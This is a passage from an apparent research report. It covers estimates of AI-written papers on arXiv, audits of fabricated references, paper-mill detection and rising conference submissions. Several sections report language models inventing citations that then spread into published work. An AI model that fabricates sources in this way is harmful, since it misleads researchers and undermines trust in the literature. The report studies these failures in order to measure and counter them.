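of the mixture. Suppose "comprehensive" occurs in 2% of human abstracts, 12% of AI-written ones and 4% of the new collection. Then α is (4 − 2)/(12 − 2), or 20%. In practice each adjective points to a slightly different share, so the method picks the α that makes the whole pattern of words most probable.

Alpha's error was below 2.4% in its developers' tests. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) tested it on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT was in general use. Alpha attributed 1.9% of ordinary papers to a language model, but 13.1% of review papers, perhaps because reviews have always used more of the adjectives that models use often.

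This kind of error can be corrected if it stays constant. If a share t of papers is AI-written and the method wrongly counts a fraction f of the rest, the observed share is t + (1 − t)f, so t is (observed share − f)/(1 − f). With f at 13.1%, a raw estimate of 38% for reviews falls to about 29%. The correction assumes that Alpha misses no AI-written papers. If it missed 30% of them, a corrected figure of 19% for ordinary papers should be about 27%.

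Dmitry Kobak and colleagues used a variant that needs no sample of AI-written text. They projected how often each word would appear in biomedical abstracts in 2024 from its frequency in earlier years. They took the excess over that projection as a minimum for the share of abstracts written or edited with a language model, which came to over 10%.

Word counts can be used without accusing any particular author, but they go out of date. The estimate becomes too low when new models favor different words, or when authors learn that "delve" gives them away and delete it. Researchers who read a lot of AI prose may pick up its vocabulary, which makes the estimate too high. A human draft polished by a model can contain the same adjectives as a paper written entirely by the model, so neither method can separate editing from authorship. The estimate may also be too high or too low for writers of English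 as a second language if their usual vocabulary differs from that of the reference texts.

### Classifying single papers

An AI-text detector classifies a single document as human-written or AI-written. Its developers collect texts of known origin, train a neural network to distinguish the two kinds, and choose a threshold score above which the program flags a text as AI-written. A lower threshold catches more AI-written text but also wrongly flags more human-written text.

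The developers of Pangram, a commercial detector, report error rates below 1%. Elazar and Antoniak ran it on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022 and got no false positives. If they checked 3,600 papers, as they did for later years, Pangram's false positive rate on papers like these is probably below 0.1%. Nobody knows how many AI-written papers Pangram misses, because nobody has a list of the recent papers that a model wrote.

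Edited text is hard to classify with a yes-or-no verdict. Elazar and Antoniak concede that current detectors cannot distinguish AI-assisted papers from fully AI-written ones. EditLens, a tool from 2025, instead estimates how heavily AI has edited a text. This helps with AI-edited human drafts, but a person who rewrites an AI draft thoroughly enough will presumably evade any detector based only on the prose.

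The best-known evidence that AI detectors are biased against non-native writers comes from an earlier generation of detectors. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven of them on 91 essays that people had written for an English proficiency test. On average the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Many of the detectors measured how predictable each word was to a language model, and prose written with a limited vocabulary is predictable, as AI-written text is. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the test essays, the average rate fell to about 12%.

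Many computer scientists write English as a second language, so Pangram's clean result on older arXiv papers suggests that newer detectors handle such writing better. The result does not cover people whose English has since been shaped by AI tools. This matters for AI safety in particular because, in ETO's figures, the number of articles in the field with an author at a Chinese organization grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for those with an author at an American one.

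### A small error rate in a large archive

Suppose arXiv receives 40,000 papers in a month, 8,000 of them AI-written. A detector that flags 90% of the AI-written papers and 1% of the 32,000 written by people would flag 7,200 papers correctly and 320 wrongly. The wrongly flagged papers would be only about 4% of all those flagged, but there would be nearly 4,000 of them over a year.

The same detector's flags are much less reliable where AI-written papers are rare. If only 800 of the 40,000 papers are AI-written, it flags 720 of them correctly and 392 others wrongly, so 35% of the papers it flags were written by people. Some fields have nearly this low a share of AI-written papers. By Pangram's count, about 3% of arXiv's mathematics papers in 2025 were AI-written. Old papers are an extreme case. Physics Today puts arXiv's holdings at nearly 3 million preprints, most of which predate ChatGPT,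 and a 1% error rate produces 20,000 false flags for every 2 million papers that people wrote.

To estimate only the total, one can subtract the expected false positives, as Elazar and Antoniak did with Alpha. A moderator of a preprint server or forum who is deciding about one author can't make this correction and needs other evidence.

### Reviews and other papers on arXiv

In October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting computer science reviews and position papers that had not passed peer review. It blamed a rise in AI-written submissions but published no figures. Elazar and Antoniak tried to measure whether reviews were the main problem.

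The study sampled 36,000 computer science papers posted from 2020 to 2025, and others from mathematics, physics and statistics. A language model sorted each paper by its title and abstract, putting reviews, surveys and position papers in one group and everything else in another. The study then applied Alpha to the whole sample and Pangram to 100 papers a month in each field, using only titles and abstracts because arXiv's first screening also uses only those.

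Both methods found more AI-written text in reviews than in other papers. From 2023 to 2025, Alpha's corrected estimate rose from 12.9% to 28.2% for computer science reviews and from 6.2% to 18.9% for other papers. Pangram's estimate rose from 7.4% to 43.3% for reviews and from 2.7% to 23.3% for other papers. Pangram's 2025 estimates are uncertain because the counts Elazar and Antoniak give for that year work out to 39.4% for reviews and 18.9% for other papers. The 2025 Pangram sample also contained only about 95 reviews, so the estimate for reviews could be off by ten percentage points from sampling alone.

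Reviews are a small share of computer science papers, however. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that arXiv posted about 12,000 reviews and 142,000 other papers in 2025. Pangram's results, scaled up to those totals, give 4,783 AI-written reviews and 26,801 other AI-written papers, nearly six times as many. With Alpha, the ratio is almost eight. A ban on every review would have left about 85% of the papers that Pangram flagged.

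A ban would also hit some fields much harder than others:

| arXiv category | Share that are reviews or position papers | Share flagged as AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and Society | 49% | 20% |
| Software Engineering | 23% | 11% |
| Human-Computer Interaction | 23% | 11% |
| Artificial Intelligence | 16% | 13% |
| Cryptography and Security | 15% | 14% |
| Information Retrieval | 13% | 8% |
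| Computation and Language | 9% | 9% |
| Machine Learning | 6% | 10% |
| Robotics | 4% | 7% |
| Computer Vision | 2% | 7% |

The first column shows the largest share of papers each category could lose, since reviews that have passed peer review are still welcome. Alignment papers mostly go to Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and Computation and Language, which could lose between 6% and 16% of their papers. Work on AI policy often goes to Computers and Society, which could lose half. When Elazar and Antoniak grouped papers by topic instead, "safety research" had the highest share of reviews, at 59.7%, but that general library heading covers much more than AI safety.

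Elazar and Antoniak conclude that the ban makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time. Their counts support this if each AI-written paper takes about the same time to handle. But they could study only papers that arXiv had posted, because their requests for data on rejected ones failed. If moderators were already rejecting large numbers of AI-written reviews, the counts would not include that work. arXiv may also have chosen reviews because they seemed easiest to generate. Elazar and Antoniak consider this explanation but doubt that it will hold for long, since AI systems are learning to produce ordinary research papers too.

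The exact shares in the table may be somewhat inaccurate, because the language model that sorted papers into reviews and non-reviews made mistakes. On 140 hand-labeled papers it scored 92% on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed reviews and false ones. That score corresponds to mislabeling about four of the 83 non-reviews, or 5%. Since reviews are rare, the same error rate across arXiv would mean that more than half of the papers labeled as reviews were not reviews. The real rate is probably lower, because half the hand-labeled papers came from a search for words like "survey" and were unusually easy to confuse.

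Elazar and Antoniak also ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, and it flagged 58% of them. People had apparently written most of each remaining paper and used a model for the abstract. Counted by full text, 26% of the reviews from 2025 and 16% of the other papers were AI-written. These figures leave out AI-written papers with human-written abstracts.

The Alpha and Pangram methods both estimate that there were 30,000 to 32,000 AI-written computer science papers in 2025. For 2023, Alpha gives about 5,200 and Pangram about 2,000. The estimated growth is therefore sixfold with Alpha and sixteenfold with Pangram, so a quoted growth rate should include the method used.

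### Surveys as a "DDoS attack"

Newcomers use surveys to learn what a field believes. In *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) compare the growth in surveys to a distributed denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with so many requests that real users can't get through. They collected 10,063 computer science papers posted on arXiv from 2020 to 2024 with words such as "survey" or "overview" in the title. The yearly number rose throughout the period, and faster from about 2022. So did the number of authors who posted more than three surveys in a month with fewer than two collaborators.

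The "AI-generated scores" that Lin and colleagues report for these surveys are a detector's estimates of how likely it is that AI wrote the text. They do not measure a survey's quality, and they are subject to the errors of the detector, which is itself an AI system. Lin and colleagues also checked with two other detectors. The measure rose by 71% in 2023 and 53% in 2024 with MAGE, and by 31% and 42% with DeTeCtive. Both measures had also risen in 2021, by 16% and 23% respectively, before ChatGPT existed, so something else must have caused that part of the increase. Lin and colleagues do not correct for it.

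Correcting for false positives can lower a count substantially. A detection company found that the share of arXiv papers with high AI scores rose from about 3.6% in late 2022 to 6.2% at the end of 2023. ChatGPT had only just been released in late 2022, so most of the 3.6% were probably false positives. Subtracting them with the formula used for Alpha reduces the 2023 figure to about 2.7%.

Their data on overlap are more interesting, because repetition wastes readers' time whether a person or an AI wrote the text. Surveys on similar topics shared less than 40% of their references before 2022 and more than 60% afterward, while two arbitrary surveys shared less than 1%. The average similarity of the surveys' abstracts, on a scale where identical texts score 1, rose from 0.60 in 2022 to 0.84 in 2023, then fell to 0.80. In about one month, the researchers found more than five reviews of the Model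 Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software.

The samples behind these comparisons were small, and human authors writing on a fashionable topic would also cite the same famous papers. But if the pattern is real, five surveys on a topic may be worth little more than one. Lin and colleagues offer examples and other people's findings on quality, such as missing landmark papers and disordered outlines, but they did not grade the 10,063 surveys.

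### Other causes of growth

AI-written papers account for less than half of the recent growth in computer science papers on arXiv. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that arXiv posted about 76,000 computer science papers in 2023 and 154,000 in 2025. Papers with AI-written abstracts made up 32% of the increase according to Alpha and 38% according to Pangram. The number of other papers grew by 64% to 74% in those two years. Some of them no doubt contain AI text that the methods missed, and their authors may have used AI for code or analysis. But many of the flagged papers would have appeared without AI, with worse abstracts.

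AI research was growing quickly before AI writing tools arrived. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) dates the acceleration to 2015 and links it to deep learning and the spread of open datasets. The number of authors also rose. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) covers papers accepted at five leading conferences from 2017 to 2025 and finds the steepest growth after 2022. That timing is consistent with the arrival of AI writing tools, but also with a surge of investment and new researchers, and the data can't separate these causes.

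AI can also help researchers produce more papers. In *Science* in December 2025, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues compared authors whose abstracts had begun to show signs of AI use with similar authors whose abstracts had not. The first group then posted about a third more papers on arXiv and over 50% more on two preprint servers for biology and social science. The gain was largest, between 43% and 89%, for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions. This suggests that much of the benefit goes to people who had found writing in English a barrier.

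The comparison probably overstates the effect, because authors who are about to publish a lot have more reason to start using AI, and those who post more abstracts have more chances to trigger the detection method. More papers also don't necessarily mean more results. Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers with complex prose used to be more likely to be accepted by journals. Among AI-assisted papers, those with complex prose were less likely to be accepted, so polish was no longer a useful sign of quality.

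None of these methods tests whether a paper is correct. They also do not detect the copying of conclusions that causes the harm in Kuhle's model, since an author can take an answer from a language model and explain it in their own words. Avasthi argues that much of the rise on arXiv reflects faster science, now that AI agents can run analyses overnight. Claude organized Avasthi's complaints and ideas into a draft of the post that makes this argument, and Avasthi then disputed and revised the draft. A detector might well flag the post, but that would not be a reason to think its argument is wrong.

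## Audits of false references and paper mills

Checking whether a paper's conclusion is correct can take days, but checking whether a work it cites exists usually takes only a minute or two. References are therefore one of the few parts of a paper that researchers can check by the million. A fabricated reference, a citation to a work that does not exist, is good evidence that the authors never looked at that source, but much weaker evidence of problems with their experiments.

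Several groups have recently searched the literature for fabricated references, and their results differ widely. One researcher reported that 17% of the references in a set of AI surveys could not be traced, then corrected the figure to 0.14%. Most of the difference comes from how auditors read the references and what they count as false.

### How a reference audit works

An auditor extracts the reference list from each paper, usually with software that reads the PDF, and splits each reference into a title, authors, venue and year. A program then looks up the titles in scholarly databases, such as Crossref and Semantic Scholar, and flags any title without a close match. A typical rule requires about 90% of the characters to agree, which allows for a typo or a missing word. People then search for the flagged works by hand. Some are real works that the databases lack, some are garbled versions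 of real works, and some can't be traced.

Searching by hand for each flagged reference takes the most labor in an audit and changes the result the most. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers at eight AI and security conferences through a checking program, which flagged 2,530. Sixteen people spent about a month on the flagged references and confirmed only 739 as invalid. In a similar audit of computing education papers, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), researchers confirmed 30 of 464 candidates. Publishing the raw flags would have overstated the count more than threefold in the first audit and more than fifteenfold in the second.

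Garbled references were common before language models existed, and readers can usually still find the cited work. They made up 136 of the 739 false references that Xu and colleagues confirmed. The other 603 were untraceable, but people, rather than language models, may have produced some of those too. For example, a paper at a security conference in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, cited a 2021 conference paper whose title does not appear in that conference's proceedings.

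### Machine-learning conferences

Xu and colleagues found at least one invalid reference in 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024, on average, and in 1.61% of papers from 2025. That is about 235 of the 14,607 papers from 2025, whereas the earlier rate would have given about 130. More than half of the affected 2025 papers might therefore have had an invalid reference even without any recent change in how people write.

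The rise was steeper in language processing. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) checked 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL, EMNLP and their workshops. It found false references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.3%) and 275 from 2025 (2.6%). At EMNLP 2025, the latest meeting it covered, the share was 3.7%. It counted a reference as false if it resembled a real paper but had at least two details wrong, such as the title and the authors. It checked only references that mentioned arXiv or a conference in the field, so it probably missed some. The organizers of ACL 2026 later found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 papers they had already accepted.

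Two audits of NeurIPS 2025 papers found very different rates of false references. GPTZero, which sells AI-text detectors, scanned more than 4,000 accepted papers with a separate reference-checking tool, and its staff checked each flagged reference by hand. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) counts 100 fabricated references in 53 papers from that scan, or about 1% of those scanned. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports a rate of roughly 5%, even though it counts only papers with at least two likely false references.

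Different definitions are unlikely to explain the gap, since both audits counted real titles with the wrong authors. Part of it may come from errors by RefChecker, the program that Russinovich and colleagues built. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested it and four other tools on 104 references that they had verified themselves. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 problematic references but also flagged 36 of the 71 valid ones. False flags must have been far rarer in the conference audit, which used stricter criteria and usually flagged under 1% of all references. But if a program wrongly flags even 0.7% of valid references at random, about one in twenty papers with 50 references will have two or more false flags. A constant error of this sort would not explain why Russinovich and colleagues saw rates rise at several conferences after ChatGPT's release,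 so the rise is more reliable than the rates themselves.

People also disagree about what a fabricated reference implies for the rest of the paper. The NeurIPS board said that such errors do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content (quoted in Goldman 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). The board suggested that an author might give a language model a partial description of a real work and ask it to format the reference. At least one entry on GPTZero's list fits this explanation, because it gives the title of a real paper about web-browsing agents but names the authors as John Doe and Jane Smith.

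Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, argues in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that if authors clearly did not check a model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". arXiv now bans such authors for a year. Some evidence suggests that false references go with other faults. arXiv's moderators do not systematically check references, but the manuscripts they rejected contained false ones at 4.5 times the rate of those they accepted. However, Russinovich and colleagues also found likely false references in award-winning papers. A false reference is a reason to check a paper more closely, but it is poor grounds for discarding an experiment that others can rerun.

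None of these audits focused on alignment papers. The most direct evidence is a breakdown of EMNLP 2025 by research area, in which Sakai and colleagues list "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" among the areas with a higher share of papers with false references. They suggest that conferences struggle to find qualified reviewers for new areas. However, only 105 papers were affected across all areas in the main proceedings and their companion volume, so the numbers for each area are small. Interpretability, which overlaps with alignment, had a lower share. The word "preference", common in work on training models from human feedback, was also more typical of papers without a false reference.

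### arXiv and medical journals

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method, which estimates how many references are fabricated without judging each one. The researchers took 111 million references from arXiv, two other preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Their first search matched 95.1% of the references. They then removed items that were not academic works, repaired badly extracted titles and searched Google Scholar for the rest. Some references had no match even before ChatGPT, so the researchers subtracted that earlier share from the share still unmatched and treated the excess as fabricated.

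By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for social science and law. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the arrival of AI search and research assistants, which supply references as well as prose. They project 146,932 fabricated references across the four archives for 2025. Nearly two thirds of the fabricated references they estimate for August were in PubMed Central, so the problem affects journals as much as preprints.

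Subtracting a baseline corrects for gaps in the databases as long as those gaps stay constant. It would not correct for authors citing obscure or very recent works more often than they used to. But Zhao and colleagues also found more unmatched references in the arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (correlation 0.44), which supports their explanation.

Maxim Topaz and colleagues reported much lower numbers for biomedicine in a research letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They examined 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. According to HealthDay (2026), they could verify the 97.1 million of 125.6 million references that had a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one record in the main medical database. They compared each record with the cited work, and if the two did not match, they searched other databases for the title. They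 used a language model to help separate fabrications from formatting differences. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) puts the share of papers with fabricated references at one in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

The two audits of PubMed Central give very different rates of fabricated references. In the *Lancet* audit by Topaz and colleagues, papers had about 39 checked references each, and one paper in 458 had fabricated references, with about 1.4 in each affected paper. That is roughly 0.008% of references. The estimate from Zhao and colleagues is more than 30 times as high. The most likely reason is that an invented paper has no PubMed identifier of its own. Topaz and colleagues could detect an invented paper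 only if the reference carried another work's identifier, and they excluded the 23% of references that had no identifier. As Practical Neurology notes, they estimated how many of their findings were correct but not how many fabrications they missed. Their figures are best read as a minimum with a clear upward trend. They also did not determine the cause, which could be careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct or paper mills.

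### A rate of 17% that became 0.14%

In January 2026, Kemal İlter posted a preprint reporting that 17.0% of the references in 50 recent surveys of language models were "phantoms", meaning they led to no work. After a reader asked how that figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown of errors, İlter re-examined the data. The corrected version from November, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), replaced the figure with 0.14%.

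The first audit had extracted references from PDFs. Where the extraction lost a space, the program joined a paper's identifier to the word after it, looked up the combined string and recorded a fabrication when the lookup failed. It also treated fragments of tables as references, and it recovered nothing from 16 of the 50 papers. For the second audit, İlter read the references from the papers' source files. None of the 939 supposed phantoms was a fabrication. The new program verified 652 of them at once as real works, and 208 did not correspond to any reference.

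The second audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, nine of them in papers that the first audit had failed to read. Most were what İlter calls chimeric, meaning they combined parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One cited a paper on "value-based biases" in language models by Schramowski, Ceyda Turan and Nora Andersen. It resembles a real paper on moral bias by Schramowski, Cigdem Turan, Nico Andersen and others, which has a different title and appeared in a different journal. Two of the 13 gave the correct arXiv identifier of the work they distorted, so a program that checked only the identifier would have accepted them.

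Claude, a language model, helped prepare İlter's verdicts, and no second person checked them independently, which is a weakness. But even if all four unresolved references were fabricated, the fabrication rate would be only 0.19%.

Of the 326 references that İlter had to look at more closely, 79 were blog posts, model cards, technical reports and other gray literature that the program had not recognized. Alignment papers constantly cite forum posts and system cards, so a careless audit of the field could easily report a high rate of fabrication when most of the references it flagged were real gray literature.

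The audits by İlter and by Zhao and colleagues are both consistent with a minority of papers that each contain a few false references among real ones, though they appear to disagree about whether a few papers are responsible for most of the false references. İlter found 11 of the 13 fabrications in two papers, but those papers had long reference lists, and only about 2% of their references were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues rejected the idea that a few bad papers are responsible. On arXiv, the share of papers in which at least half the references were unmatched rose by only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points for papers in which up to a tenth were unmatched.

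| Audit | Papers covered | What counted as false | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences | Title untraceable or badly wrong | 1.6% of papers in 2025 |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three language-processing conferences | Work untraceable, or two or more details wrong | 2.6% of papers in 2025 |
| GPTZero | NeurIPS 2025 | Work untraceable or altered | About 1% of papers |
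| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | At least two references with no such work or largely wrong authors | About 5% of papers |
| Zhao and colleagues | arXiv | Untraceable titles above the level before ChatGPT | 0.39% of references in August 2025 |
| Topaz and colleagues | PubMed Central | Identifier points elsewhere and title untraceable | 0.2% of papers in 2025 |
| İlter | 50 surveys of language models | Work invented or recombined from real ones | 0.14% of references |

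A rate per paper can look very different from a rate per reference. İlter's rate is 0.14% of references but 8% of papers (four out of 50), because these surveys cite about 186 works each.

### How false references spread

Xu and colleagues surveyed 94 researchers about their references. Most of those who described how they prepare them relied on Google Scholar's "Cite" button, and 41.5% of all 94 said they paste entries without checking them. One bad entry can therefore reach many papers. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust, in 16 papers and traced it to the citation button on OpenReview, the site that hosts many conferences' reviews.

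Sakai and colleagues give an example from AI safety. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar both omit the first author of a 2019 OpenAI paper on safe exploration, the problem of letting an agent learn by trial and error without doing damage. Hundreds of later citations also repeat an incorrect arXiv identifier for the paper. Because the paper is real, these mistakes deny its first author credit and waste some of its readers' time, but they do not spread a false claim.

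An invented work can look real because Google Scholar lists works found only in other papers' references. Sakai and colleagues found an entry for a paper on "distraction-based" prompts for jailbreaking (getting a model to break its rules). The entry lists the paper under ACL 2024, but the proceedings contain nothing like it, and at least two later papers cite it. Zhao and colleagues report that the share of references to invented works has grown steeply since 2024. Repeated citation of these works also makes audits harder. Zhao and colleagues' method accepts a title as real if several papers cite it consistently, so it misses the most widely cited invented works.

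Most fabricated references get through the checks before publication. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those in arXiv submissions get past the moderators. They also compared 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with the published journal versions, which still contained 85.3% of the fabricated references. Among PubMed Central journals, the rate of fabricated references was much higher in the least influential tenth and much lower in the most influential tenth, with no consistent trend in between.

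AI tools differ greatly in how often they invent references. Xu and colleagues asked 13 language models for references in 40 areas of computer science, and the share that were fabricated ranged from 14% to 95%. Literature tools such as Elicit, Consensus and Undermind retrieve papers from an index and use ordinary code to attach the references. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, checked 100 references from such tools and concluded that they almost never invent one. But they do repeat errors in the index. As AI agents take over more literature searches, they could copy a bad entry into many papers faster than people do.

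Retrieval can also narrow what researchers read, even when it makes no errors. Zhao and colleagues found that in papers with unmatched references, the real references were more skewed toward prominent authors than the references in comparable papers. If language models recommended many of those works, researchers who rely on such recommendations will see less work by newcomers. This would add to the loss of readers that Kuhle's model predicts for newcomers.

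It is unclear how much these loops have already distorted later research. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records and found much less direct evidence for long-term feedback through reused papers than for the rise in output. There are documented cases of copied references, but someone can copy a reference without coming to believe something false because of it.

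### Real sources that do not support the claim

A reader who looks for an invented source will discover the problem at once, but to discover that a real source does not support a claim, the reader has to find the relevant passage and understand it. Zhao and colleagues consider unsupported claims of this kind more common than invented sources, and Tay names them as the main fault that remains in AI literature tools. The reference audits described so far would not detect them, because they check only that a work exists and do not compare it with the sentence that cites it.

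People often misrepresented their sources before they had language models. In 2025 Christopher Baethge and Hannah Jergas combined the results of studies in which researchers had checked citations in medical papers against their sources. About 17% of the citations were inaccurate, roughly half of them seriously. There may be no comparable figure for alignment. Suppose an overall safety assessment drew on 100 papers with 50 references each. If the medical rate applied, those papers would contain about 400 serious misstatements of a source. At the rate Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv, they would also contain about 20 fabricated references.

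Such a claim can spread even when its source is real and takes only a minute to read. In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients who had received opioids. In 2017 Pamela Leung and colleagues counted 608 citations of the letter. Of these, 72% used it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 81% did not mention that the patients were in the hospital.

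Something similar could easily happen in alignment research. The journal paper on emergent misalignment reports a 20% rate of misaligned answers for one model on a selected set of questions. An author might cite this as the rate for language models in general. Papers that copied the claim would then look like further sources for it, although none of them had tested it.

### How investigators detect paper mills

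A paper mill is a business or network that mass-produces papers for sale or credit. Investigators rarely have direct proof that a mill produced a particular paper, so they look for signs of mass production. Most of those signs predate language models, which have made some less reliable and others more reliable.

The best-known sign of a paper mill is odd wording. To get past plagiarism checks, mills ran copied text through software that replaced words with synonyms, even in technical terms. In 2021, Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov called the results "tortured phrases", such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence and "profound neural organization" for deep neural network. These phrases still help identify old papers, but a mill that uses a language model can avoid them, because the model can paraphrase text without damaging its technical terms. Careless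 users of language models leave other traces. Dietterich mentions manuscripts that still contain the model's offer to make further changes.

Papers from one mill may also share a template, with the same sentences in the same order and a different gene or disease filled in, or they may present the same image as the result of different experiments. Software can find both kinds of reuse by comparing papers. These comparisons will probably catch less as mills adopt language models, which can vary the sentences, and image generators, which can supply a new picture each time. Templates may still be visible in the design of a study, because rewording a paper does not change which analysis it reports.

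Networks of people are harder to disguise. Some mills advertise places on the author list of a paper that a journal has already accepted. Anna Abalkina compared more than 1,000 such offers from a Russian company with later publications, and traced more than 400 papers by matching titles, dates and the number of places for sale. Other investigators look for co-authors with no plausible connection, or for groups of papers that cite the same unrelated work. Better writing does not hide these patterns, but the patterns depend on authors buying papers, which is unnecessary for those who can generate a paper alone.

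Language models have made one sign of paper mills, a surge of papers that follow the same formula, much stronger. In 2025, Matt Spick, Tulsi Suchak and colleagues searched for papers that used a large public health survey from the United States to link one factor to one disease. They found about four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Even if each paper is honest, together they can mislead, because testing thousands of pairs will produce many links by chance. Of 28 reported links with depression, only 13 remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

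Many independent authors may have had the same idea, so a burst of similar papers does not prove that a mill was involved. The equivalent in alignment would be a sudden run of papers that each apply an existing honesty test to another model, which a useful replication effort would also produce. To tell mill output from replication, a reader would need to know how many combinations of test and model the authors tried and did not report.

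### Estimates of scale

Estimates of how many papers come from mills depend on which signs investigators look for. Adam Day compared the text of published papers with that of known mill products, and *Nature* reported in 2023 that he had found about 70,000 suspiciously similar papers from 2022. They made up 1.5% to 2% of all papers that year, and the share was about 3% in biology and medicine. A 2022 study for two publishing organizations found that the share of suspect submissions ranged from 2% to 46% across the journals it examined. Mills evidently concentrate on particular journals, so an average for all of science is a poor guide to any one field.

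In 2025 Reese Richardson and colleagues estimated that the number of suspected mill papers had been doubling every year and a half, while the literature as a whole doubled about every 15 years. The estimate depends on which papers people have flagged, so some of the growth could come from more people looking, although that effect would have to be very large to explain the whole difference. Most of the papers used in the estimate predate ChatGPT, so mills were expanding rapidly without language models.

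### Mills in machine learning and alignment

Paper mills have operated in computing for some time. Cabanac and colleagues found many of their examples of tortured phrases in a journal about microprocessors, and computing journals were among those hit hardest when the publisher Wiley retracted more than 8,000 articles from its Hindawi imprint in 2023. Times Higher Education cites newer work by Abalkina showing that mills offered many conference papers for sale before they were submitted. A paper has a good chance of acceptance at most of these outlets. A place at NeurIPS is harder to sell because the conference accepts only about a quarter of submissions, so the seller cannot promise acceptance.

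Preprint servers are easier to exploit, and Abalkina also reports a rise in preprints posted to increase citation counts. Google Scholar counts citations from preprints, and in a 2025 test Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues bought 50 citations to a fictional researcher for $300. Machine learning relies on arXiv and Google Scholar as much as any field does, so its citation counts are vulnerable to this trade even if its leading conferences are not.

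It is not known whether mills have produced alignment papers, and none of the studies above looked for them. Mills probably have little reason to produce them. A typical customer needs a certain number of journal articles or citations for a degree or a promotion, and may pay up to several thousand dollars to be listed as an author on one paper. The employer counts the articles and may never read them. Alignment research offers few rewards for the number of articles alone. Its employers and fellowship programs are fairly small and often interview applicants about their work, so a bought paper would be of limited use to someone who could not explain it. A forum post would not count toward most promotions.

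Alignment researchers compete for visibility, jobs and fellowships. In a Times Higher Education article, Goldman notes that a strong showing at NeurIPS can lead directly to job offers, and Richardson observes that a paper on arXiv can confer status in AI even before anyone has reviewed it. An applicant with a language model can now produce several plausible papers in the weeks before a deadline. Ma groups such low-effort authors with paper mills because both benefit when a paper only has to look sound.

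For alignment, the greater risk is therefore probably authors who mass-produce papers for themselves. Zhao and colleagues offer some indirect support for this. Authors on arXiv whose papers contained fabricated references published 62% fewer papers than comparable authors before 2023, but by 2025 they were publishing about as many. Investigators who looked for sales offers or unlikely co-authors would find nothing wrong with such an author's work. They would have more success comparing the author's papers with one another to see whether each reports a new experiment or the same one under a different title.

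## Conference peer review under load

Most alignment papers that pass formal peer review do so at machine-learning conferences. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS have similar review processes. Authors upload an anonymous manuscript to OpenReview, the website that hosts the reviews, and the organizers assign it to three or four reviewers, most of whom have written papers themselves. Each reviewer lists the paper's strengths and weaknesses and scores it. The authors reply, and the reviewers discuss the reply and may change their scores. An area chair, who handles a batch of papers, then recommends acceptance or rejection. According to NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle*, the area chair's judgment largely determines the program. Organizers can also "desk-reject" a paper for breaking a rule, regardless of its merits.

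### Submissions and reviewers

Submissions have grown very quickly. The NeurIPS figures below come from *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). The 2025 figure for ICLR comes from *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), and the 2026 figure comes from a retrospective by ICLR (2026). The ICML figures come from Wikipedia's article *International Conference on Machine Learning*. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the growth of AAAI, a broader AI conference.

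| Conference | Earlier submissions | Later submissions | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 128% in five years |
| ICLR | 11,603 (2025) | 19,525 (2026) | 68% in one year |
| ICML | 12,107 (2025) | 24,371 (2026) | 101% in one year |
| AAAI | about 15,000 (2025) | over 30,000 (2026) | about 100% in one year |

NeurIPS 2025, ICLR 2026 and ICML 2026 together received about 65,000 submissions. The number of distinct papers was smaller, because these conferences reject roughly three quarters of submissions and many authors resubmit to the next one.

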